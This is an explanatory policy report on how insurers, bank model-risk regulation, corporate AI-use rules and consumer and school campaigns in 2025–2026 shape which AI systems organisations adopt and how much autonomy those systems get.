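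The insurer can change the firm's choice between the agent and the drafting system even if its prices are imprecise. The agent saves the firm $80,000 more, so the firm switches to the drafting system if the agent's premium is at least $80,000 higher. An $80,000 premium gap is about 59% of the true difference in risk.

An insurer could not keep charging $80,000 for every system. If every customer picked the agent, the insurer would pay out an average of $150,000 per policy and lose $70,000 on each. If it raised the price to $150,000 for everyone, a firm with a drafting system would pay more for insurance than the system saves. The safer customers would leave, and the insurer would keep the riskier ones, a problem called adverse selection. The Geneva Association found a hint of this when it surveyed 600 businesses in early 2025. Those that had suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance more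 than the others did.

If insurers exclude all AI risks, a firm under strict liability must itself pay for any harm its agent causes. A large firm would choose the agent with checks, since it knows whether its own checks are in place, but a firm with only $5 million to lose would still run the agent without them. A broad exclusion restrains no firm if negligence law excuses careful ones, since they would owe no damages for insurance to cover.

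Insurers collect little information on how their customers use AI, according to a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market. For AI agents, logs could help fill this gap. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) uses step-by-step records of what agents did to estimate and limit their risk. On 1,000 records of coding agents at work, controls based on those records cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Records are plentiful in coding, so these results are weaker evidence about an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

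Independent inspectors could also check AI systems. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five organisations to verify AI systems, starting in July 2027. Verification is voluntary, and would count as evidence in a company's favour if somebody sued it. CSIS recommends licensing verifiers nationally, but its research was paid for by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.

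Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers and would look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a state would license the verifiers, and that an insurer relying on their reports would still have its own money at stake. The second point is persuasive only if the insurer has enough money at stake to read the reports critically.

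### Would insurers use what they know?

Legal scholars have disagreed for over a decade about whether insurers make their customers safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate risky behaviour better than governments, because they gather detailed information about accidents and lose money if they misjudge it. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less. An insurer that pays to discover a useful precaution cannot easily stop its competitors from recommending it too. It can also stay profitable by charging a risky group of customers more without making them safer.

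Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since applied these doubts to AI. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, where they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and asked policyholders to do little about security. They expect AI insurers to do the same, and want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that insured companies may take less care, but thinks the result depends on how careful they would have been without insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that does not burn, so it has a stronger reason to pay for fireproofing.

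According to Trout, AI developers are in a similar position to the homeowner. Their safety research helps rivals that did not pay for it, and competition for customers pushes them to spend on capability instead. A serious accident at one company could also turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear power. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from preventing accidents at any of them.

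Trout argues that an insurer could help even if it cannot tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. Premiums based on crude measures, such as a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys AI, still rise as the company uses more AI. They would therefore discourage excessive use, which negligence law does not do. Such premiums might reduce how much AI a company uses, but they would not affect its choice between the agent and the drafting system in the table. Both would do the same work for the same firm, so the insurer would charge the same premium for either unless it counted the actions a system takes without approval.

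The best historical evidence for Trout's side comes from industries where the law clearly made someone pay for harm. After US states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved over the same period, so it is uncertain how much of the decline was due to insurers.

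Nuclear insurers also proved good at judging rare accidents with little data. In the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time put it at one in 20,000.

Nuclear insurers judged about a hundred reactors whose designs changed slowly, and a federal agency also inspected them. AI is changing much faster, and Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to keep up. Insurers may also protect customers from lawsuits instead of preventing harm, for example by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings out of writing. Trout proposes disclosure laws and strict liability for catastrophes. These proposals overlap with what Schwarcz and Wolff want, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about what insurers would do on their own.

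Abraham, one of the sceptics from 2022, is more optimistic that companies will be able to buy cover. In May 2026 Abraham and Catherine Sharkey wrote that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market should follow. Both of Abraham's positions could be right, in which case AI insurance would be easy to buy, but insurers would do little to check how companies use AI, and the firm in the table would choose the agent.

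Much of the support for AI insurance comes from people who want companies to use more AI. AIUC's founders launched the company in 2025 to bring agents "safely into the enterprise world" (Fortune, 2025). Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI vendors buy insurance to reassure large customers, and have to adopt safeguards to get it. They cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their AI projects for fear of errors. If insurance calms that fear, it speeds up adoption as well as adding safeguards. China's government has made this an explicit aim, and in March 2026 it told insurers to develop products for AI and other priority technologies.

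### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works best when losses are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $15 million loss, and charges each $150,000 a year, or $150 million in total. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing $150 million, and will see more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. But if the losses all come from a flaw in a model that every firm uses, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $15 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer would need a hundred years' premiums to survive the bad year.

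AI insurers face the risk that one fault will cause many claims at once. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says the industry cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982 for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. CSIS says that AI fails three of them, but its summary of key judgments includes the frequency of losses, while its fuller discussion lists their average size instead. The Geneva Association's summary supports the fuller discussion, since it identifies the worst problems as the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much less the insurer knows than its customer. The association expects AI to produce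 enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from. It also calls its ratings subjective, so they are better read as a ranking of problems than as proof that nobody can insure AI.

Insurers can limit their exposure to a shared failure by keeping cover small, which helps explain the $25–50 million limits, or by excluding such failures. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider, since private insurers cannot yet cover them. Under that exclusion, if a flaw in a frontier model caused the firm's $15 million loss, its insurer would reject the claim. A typical contract would limit the developer's liability to a year's fees, or $60,000 in the earlier example, so the firm would bear nearly all the cost of a flaw that only the developer could have fixed.

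An insurer might charge a customer more for relying on a very popular model, because many of its other customers rely on it too. That would encourage some buyers to switch to less common models, but those could be just as capable.

AI developers have trouble finding enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can spread the cost of a loss over several years, but it is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner. For now, outside insurers therefore have more influence over a small company that deploys an agent than over the developer that trained the model.

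### Compulsory insurance and a government backstop

An insurer's refusal to provide cover would matter far more if insurance were compulsory. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications, along with strict liability for some AI harms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, as they already require of nuclear plants. Weil's proposal is unusual in tying the amount of cover to a system's capabilities.

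Under compulsory insurance, the firm with $5 million could no longer run the agent uninsured. If premiums matched the risk, it would choose the drafting system, or the agent with checks if the insurer could verify them. But if insurers charged everyone $80,000, the firm would have to buy a badly priced policy and would still choose the agent. Compulsory insurance therefore changes the firm's choice only if insurers can tell riskier systems from safer ones.

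The amount of cover a law required would matter just as much. A deployer could probably buy $25 million of cover today, but specialist insurers offer at most about $50 million, so a requirement of $1 billion would work like the rule at the oil terminals. Companies would have to stop using the affected systems until insurers or governments offered more. Lawmakers who tied the amount to capability could in effect ban some models, perhaps without meaning to.

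Trout proposes starting with a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. AI developers would insure one another against catastrophe and pay according to their risk and how much AI they deploy. Since each would share the cost of the others' accidents, they would have reason to watch one another. But American competition law would stop the mutual from arbitrarily refusing to admit a developer, so it would have to rely mostly on prices and inspections. If developers did not form a mutual voluntarily, Trout suggests the government could require catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly.

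For still larger losses, several proposals copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable in the United States. Each reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the federal government backs both layers. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

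Suppose the fund holds $20 billion, funded equally by five developers, and one of them causes $40 billion of damage. Private insurers pay $500 million, each developer pays $4 billion, and the government pays the remaining $19.5 billion. The four developers that did nothing wrong lose as much as the one that caused the disaster, so they have a strong reason to demand better safety from it. But the developer at fault pays only a tenth of the damage. If it were rich enough to pay $40 billion under strict liability, the scheme would weaken that developer's reason to take care.

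CSIS prefers to prepare such a backstop now and introduce it later, once a national database of AI incidents shows what losses to expect. It also points out that nuclear accidents are easier to identify than AI accidents. The United States has about a hundred reactors, all in known places, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. A law would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, or insurers and the government would spend years in court over who should pay.

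A government backstop could also speed up AI development. Electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their potential losses, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act partly to get the plants built. If the government covered AI catastrophes without charging developers for the risk, it would subsidise the most dangerous systems. It could instead charge more for more capable models, which would give developers a reason to limit capability, but officials would have to set the charge by judging the risk of disasters that have never happened.

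## Company rules on the AI their staff may use

Most companies must decide which AI systems their staff may use long before a court or an insurer gets involved. Banks have the longest experience with this. For decades they have used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses, and since 2011 American regulators have told them how to control those models. Banks call this model risk management, and many now apply it to chatbots and agents.

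### How a bank controls a model

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), models can cause harm because they contain errors or because staff use sound ones for the wrong job.

When a bank develops a model to predict which mortgage borrowers will default, the developers write down its purpose, and the bank adds it to an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. People who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval then validate it. They examine its design and compare its predictions with the outcomes of loans that the developers did not use. If the model predicted that 2% of a year's borrowers would default and 3.5% did, the validators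 may send it back to the developers to adjust or rebuild. The validators need enough authority in the bank to insist on this. They check models bought from vendors in the same way.

The bank also approves the model only for particular uses, so staff need a new check before using a mortgage model on small-business loans. Where the validators lack the data for a proper test, managers can restrict the model's use, add a safety margin to its results or run another model alongside it. After approval the bank keeps monitoring the model, and SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year.

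Most of these rules govern how a bank uses a model. Validation, however, could stop the bank from using a more capable model at all if nobody can show that it works.

In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out similar expectations in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. They cover models that use any technology, whether built in-house or bought, but only at firms permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

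The British definition of a model is wider than the American one. Under SR 11-7, a model produces a quantitative estimate, such as a probability of default, so a chatbot that writes to customers in arrears arguably fell outside the definition from the start. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also counts qualitative output. When several firms asked why, the PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to include AI that recommends products to customers or finds content for them.

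### The American revision of 2026

American regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the provisions on model inventories, validation, limits on use and monitoring, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a generative chatbot that explains a rejection to the applicant. Regulators expect each bank to decide which controls suit the tools outside the guidance.

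The revision is also looser for the models it does cover. Regulators now let the timing of reviews vary with the model, and they expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the 2011 guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

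In October 2025 the bank trade association CBA (2025) had asked regulators to clarify how the old guidance applied to AI, in order to promote adoption. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that SR 11-7 was meant to fight the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also recognises the risk of not using models. The replacement's introduction supports this reading, as it calls continued use of models essential to banks' competitiveness. The article does not accept that the footnote excuses banks from governing their chatbots.

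In June, US bank regulators were still pressing banks for details of their AI use and had not yet prescribed anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. By October, six people familiar with the matter had described a wider effort by banking regulators to contain AI risks, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

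### Autonomy or complexity

On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's new term for AI. It suggests ranking AI systems by the harm a failure could do, how much the bank lets them decide and how closely people supervise them. A system's technical sophistication need not affect its ranking. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents for staff.

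Liability law and insurance also affect this choice between an agent and a drafting tool. The OCC's approach favours the drafting tool, however capable the model running it.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of supervision. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and can step in. A bank might also record in advance which data an agent may reach, what it may do and when somebody should suspend it. The law firm notes that this advice creates no enforceable requirements.

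Approving every payment an agent prepares takes far more staff time than checking a sample. If an agent prepares 20,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, approving them all takes 167 hours, or about 24 people working seven hours each. Checking a 5% sample takes just over eight hours. A bank that starts with a person approving everything therefore has a strong reason to loosen the rule once its examiners will accept it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that bankers and insurers who met the Bank in late 2025 already thought agents were straining the idea of a human in the loop.

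British supervisors give banks a reason to prefer simpler models. In the consultation that led to SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) said it would expect more risk from complex models that are hard to explain. In October 2025 it told banks that simpler or more traditional techniques may be more appropriate where AI improves performance only slightly, according to slides for the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025).

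A bank that predicts loan defaults might follow that advice and keep a formula its staff understand, giving up a small gain in accuracy. The advice would influence the bank much less if it wanted software to draft letters, because it would be choosing between language models, and a cheap one is about as hard to explain as a frontier one. Classing both as complex gives the bank no reason to buy the weaker one.

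Validators also cannot rely on software that estimates which inputs drove a model's answer. The PRA's researchers found that these tools mislead when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in large real-world datasets. The ranking of the most important inputs becomes unstable, and minor inputs can rank above them. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables thought validators would have to stop trying to trace how a model turns inputs into outputs, and put more effort into testing results, monitoring and guardrails. That change would probably help the most capable models, because a better model is easier to approve if validators judge it by how often it gets the answer right.

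### Rules at three companies

Few companies outside banking publish their internal rules, but three examples show how differently such rules can work.

| Company | Rule | Capability bought | Autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | A person approves consequential actions, and some systems may only advise | Unchanged | Lower |
| Uber | Spending cap of $1,500 per employee a month | Lower for the heaviest users | Unchanged, though long agent sessions use up the cap fastest |
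| Alibaba | Staff may not use Anthropic's AI tools at work | Lower only if the permitted models are weaker | Unchanged |

ExxonMobil's separate scores for capability and permission come nearest to the OCC's framework.

Uber's cap affects employees differently depending on their work. Suppose an engineer's coding agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 200,000 in one long session. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, the session costs $88, so the cap covers 17 such sessions. With Amazon's Ergo, the session costs $10.60 and the cap covers 141. An engineer near the limit therefore has good reason to give routine work to the cheaper model, while a colleague who uses AI for emails will not reach it.

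Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, reportedly barred its staff from using Anthropic's tools, including the coding agent Claude Code, in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Blocks Staff From Using Anthropic AI Amid Security Concerns* (2026) attributes the ban to security concerns. Alibaba's engineers can switch to the company's own Qwen models. The ban reduces one developer's sales but doesn't require staff to use less AI or supervise it more closely.

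### How long approval takes

A list of approved models can unintentionally limit staff to less capable AI, because new models have to wait for approval. At the Bank of England's roundtables, participants said that cautious risk departments may delay the deployment of AI, but disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. Some of it came from a shortage of people who understand the technology, and some from a wish to fully prove compliance. Contract talks were slow because AI vendors did not always know what regulated firms need, and data protection assessments added to the delay.

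Suppose a bank takes six months to validate each AI model and then starts on the newest one available. Its staff get each model when it is six months old and use it until it is a year old, so on average the bank is nine months behind. The frontier advances by about one unit a year on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use for their marketplace data, so the bank is three quarters of a unit behind. They estimate that a model with that lead would have nearly eight times the share of an otherwise identical rival among customers who are free to choose.

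A bank that is slow to approve new models uses less capable ones at any given time, but its models still improve as fast as everyone else's. Slow approval doesn't limit how capable the bank's models can become, and a developer can expect to make the sale eventually.

### Ways round the rules

The PRA found that some banks did not follow their own policies. Their written rules rated every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but their inventories listed AI models as low. The PRA also thought that banks were checking AI models too rarely, and warned that six months between checks may be too long for a model that keeps adjusting itself to new data. It suggested that banks keep an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.

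Staff can ignore the rules too. Abigael (2026), in *Why staff using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work could create problems*, reports warnings that "shadow AI", tools that employees use without approval, can expose a company's data. Some security advice doesn't rely on a ban. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* tells security chiefs that employees may adopt OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can install themselves, whether or not the chiefs approve, and advises them on how to make that safer. Such warnings are better evidence that staff can get round a ban than of how many do.

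Staff can evade a rule on which models they use more easily than a limit on what an agent may do inside the company's own systems. An employee who may use only a weak chatbot at work can paste a contract into a stronger one on a personal phone. A more capable model then handles the company's data, with no logs and no agreement between the company and the developer. The developer may also recover some of the lost revenue through personal subscriptions. By contrast, the company's payment system can reject an agent that lacks permission. This protection is weaker when agents like OpenClaw work through an employee's own accounts, since the payment system may not be able to tell the agent from the employee.

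Vendors can also bring in AI that a company never approved. In March 2026 the British technology trade association techUK held a workshop for AI vendors, buyers, lawyers and risk managers. According to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), vendors regularly switch on AI features in products a customer already uses, sometimes without the customer's knowledge and often without contract terms that cover them. Careful checks on new purchases can therefore miss AI that arrives through a software update.

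Managers may instead encourage staff to use more AI, as some technology executives did in the spring of 2026 when they praised heavy token use. High bills changed their minds, so cost probably limited AI use at those companies more than any safety rule did.

### Why buyers seldom ask for safety evidence

A company could also make its vendors prove that their systems are safe, or pay an outside specialist to check, but few do. At techUK's workshop, participants said that buyers rarely ask for model cards, the summaries in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and known limits. Most purchasing staff do not know how to interpret a model card. Vendors disclose too little, and buyers lack the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more. Companies also designed their purchasing procedures for ordinary software, which changes far more slowly than AI.

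Demand for outside checks is also low. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, examines in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* why so few organisations use independent assurance, in which outsiders assess whether an AI system is safe and reliable. Its related article, *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, attributes the low demand more to an immature market than to indifference. Regulators have not made clear what they expect, and many deployers know little about independent assurance. Deployers are least likely to request monitoring after a system goes into use, which is when an agent's mistakes would appear. Assurers also struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* adds that rules differ from place to place and that awareness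 of the risks is limited.

Some of those who complain about low demand for AI assurance would profit if it rose. Wahl (2026), writing for the AI insurer Armilla in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, praises the Partnership's analysis, and a colleague of his took part in the workshop behind it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that does not sell assurance, reached a similar view of what drives demand. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute found that regulation such as the EU's AI Act had supplied some of the incentive so far, and that relying on the market instead would require shared definitions and practices.

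If unclear expectations are the main obstacle, American and British banking rules should lead to different results. American regulators expect a bank to validate a credit model that it buys, but the April guidance creates no such expectation for a chatbot. Britain's PRA accepts that vendors need not reveal trade secrets, but expects a bank to have enough documentation to validate its own use of any model it buys. A bank subject to the PRA's rules therefore has a reason to turn down a vendor that will not supply that documentation.

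Cost is another obstacle, because a buyer who commissions a test alone pays the full cost of a check that also helps other buyers. Suppose a thorough outside test of a frontier model costs $500,000, and the results would save each of 30 banks $50,000 in expected losses. The banks would save $1.5 million in total, but no single bank would pay for the test. If all 30 shared the cost, each would pay less than $17,000.

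Large customers have sometimes persuaded developers to change a product, but in the clearest recent cases the customer was the US government and the changes loosened restrictions. For example, Anthropic worked to stop Claude from refusing requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Banks would have a better chance of getting more safeguards if they acted together. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI vendors, while others expected the market to produce such standards in time. Those who wanted the Bank to act were trying to shorten their contract negotiations, so the standards would help them buy AI sooner as well as more safely.

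## Users, schools and consumer campaigns

Unlike employees, most people who use AI at home or in class have no risk department setting rules for them. They can complain, stop paying, or press a public body such as a school board to act for them. Between August 2025 and November 2026 people did all three, and companies sometimes gave in within days. None of the campaigns set out to limit how capable AI systems become. The protest over OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest, because users wanted to keep a weaker model, but they wanted it because they liked its manner.

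### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, its chatbot. Users had no notice period, and conversations they had begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and described a "warmth and understanding" that felt human.

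Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it again, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any withdrawal. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to customers who were leaving.

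Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Users had also complained about tight limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering. In response to the protest, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o and raised the reasoning limit to 3,000 messages a week.

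In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people excessively. GPT-5, its cooler successor, might be safer for someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis, but customers were asking for the warmer GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that Altman planned to make GPT-5 "warmer", though less polarising than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, dates the model's removal from ChatGPT to February 2026. Businesses could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company scheduled the earliest version for removal on 23 October. The remaining versions will follow in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

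Some supporters have since changed their request. On 7 October a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, without its training data or methods, so that people could run it themselves. OpenAI could then no longer correct the model's behaviour or withdraw it.

The retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026 drew similar complaints. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans thought the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. OpenAI went ahead with GPT-6.2 anyway.

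For a few months, some people chose an older model over a more capable one. They asked OpenAI to keep selling it, which the company could do while training its next model. Their attachment fits the slow turnover of role-play models on OpenRouter. People who use AI for companionship care less than programmers do about having the most capable model, but AI companies earn far more from programmers.

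### Leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over Anthropic's limits on military use, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Calls to cancel ChatGPT followed. Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use, found that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, removals ran at three times their average for the previous 30 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday.

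New downloads of ChatGPT changed less. Sensor Tower figures reported by Republic World (2026) show that they fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, after growing 14% just before the announcement. That left them about 6% below their level before the growth. Claude's downloads grew 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. By Monday Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States.

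It is much less clear whether the change lasted. Sensor Tower's count stopped on 3 March, when removals were still rising. Download and removal counts also don't show how many people moved their subscriptions. ChatGPT kept about 250 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*, an article on the marketing blog ContentGrip.

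Research on an earlier boycott shows how easily a few weeks of sales can mislead. In 2003, after France opposed the invasion of Iraq, Americans called for a boycott of French wine. Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, estimated that sales fell by 26% at the worst point and by 13% over six months. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect. They attributed the dip to the usual slump after the holidays and an earlier decline in French wine's popularity. The same problem applies to Claude's new users. ContentGrip puts Claude's web traffic at nearly four times the level of a year before, so some of them would have come anyway.

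A lasting boycott could still have cost OpenAI more than an ordinary defence contract is worth. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $480 over two years, so about 420,000 cancellations lasting that long would offset a Pentagon agreement worth the full $200 million. That equals one in 600 of ChatGPT's daily mobile users, although most of them pay nothing. The classified work may also be worth more than $200 million.

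Anthropic would need more than four million new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to replace each billion dollars lost to the supply-chain designation. Consumers rewarded the company for keeping its limits, but their support probably did not cover what the government's response cost.

The campaign concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and therefore what the military may do with a model and how far the model may act alone. People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude switched from one frontier developer to another, so total demand for frontier models may not have fallen. If many customers chose developers by their conduct for long enough, a developer would gain less from having the most capable model, but four days of app data cannot show that they did.

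### Limits in New York and Los Angeles schools

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced limits on students' use of generative AI. In March New York had proposed leaving most decisions to teachers. After parents objected, the city shelved the draft and froze software purchases over the summer, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The Los Angeles announcement surprised even members of the school board.

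| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, from preschool to 8th grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| Period | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Restriction | No software with generative AI that students use directly | No generative AI tools on district laptops and tablets |
| Method | Switch off AI features in existing products and review new purchases | Filtering software blocks AI sites and apps |
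| Still possible | Assistive technology, career courses and supervised pilots in high schools | AI on a personal device, unless the student signs in to a district account |

The New York figures come from the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), and the Los Angeles figures from Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. K-12 Dive reports that before September, Los Angeles students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship.

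The New York pilots limit how many students take part and how much time they spend with AI. At most 50,000 high-school students may join, and each may use only one of five approved tools. One of them, Quill, gives feedback on reading and writing for about 15 minutes a week. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* also bars staff from using AI to grade work or decide on promotion, but lets them use it to plan lessons.

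None of these rules depends on how capable a model is. A preschool reading tutor built on a small model falls under New York's ban, while a teacher may plan lessons with a frontier model if the district has approved the tool. The limits reduce use and, in the high-school pilots, increase supervision. They also cost developers little. If each of the 978,000 students had used a service costing $20 a year, developers would lose about $20 million, less than 0.01% of what American firms expected to spend on AI in 2026.

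### How suppliers responded

New York City told suppliers to switch off AI features in products sold under 38 citywide contracts, and said it would drop any product whose maker could not do so. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials named two of the products, the reading tutor Amira and a reading curriculum from the publisher HMH. HMH replied that its elementary curriculum had no AI for students. Amira's maker, whose tutor 222 of the city's 1,600 schools used, asked the education department how the policy would affect it. The city had not explained how it would check that companies had removed the AI.

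Google had less reason to give way. In August it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who use Google Classroom, its software for assigning and collecting schoolwork. According to Education Week (2026), districts had to decide almost immediately whether to block it. On 3 November Google reversed the default, so Gemini will stay off for school accounts until an administrator turns it on. The change affects far more children than the two cities' bans.

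But schools that refuse Google's AI tools will also lose Google Search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). Chris Phillips, a Google vice president, said the AI tools and Search were "deeply integrated". Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026) quotes Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, who called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage".

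The Los Angeles school district at first told students to ignore the AI summaries at the top of search results. Parents raised the issue at a board committee on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the summaries had disappeared from district devices. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) suggests that the district used another company's software to remove them. Fairfax County in Virginia built its own tool, and other districts are considering different search engines.

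Bargaining power explains much of the difference between Google and the smaller suppliers. New York is a major customer for a reading tutor, so its maker has good reason to offer a version without AI. Google says that 150 million students and teachers use Classroom, and the students covered by the two cities' restrictions equal less than 1% of that number. Replacing Google would also mean replacing the laptops and classroom software that schools have built their work around.

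Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that a district can hardly turn off all generative AI because it now runs inside so many products, including translation and text prediction. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, replies that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features. The new default for Gemini supports her argument, though Google refused to separate AI from Search.

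### Why single users have little effect on capability

Switching chatbots is easy, which helps a campaign start, but it also means that people can return as quickly as they left and that their money usually goes to a rival with a similar model. Someone who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude takes $240 a year from OpenAI without reducing what the industry can expect to earn from frontier AI. When a free user leaves, the developer saves some computing costs at first but loses a possible future customer.

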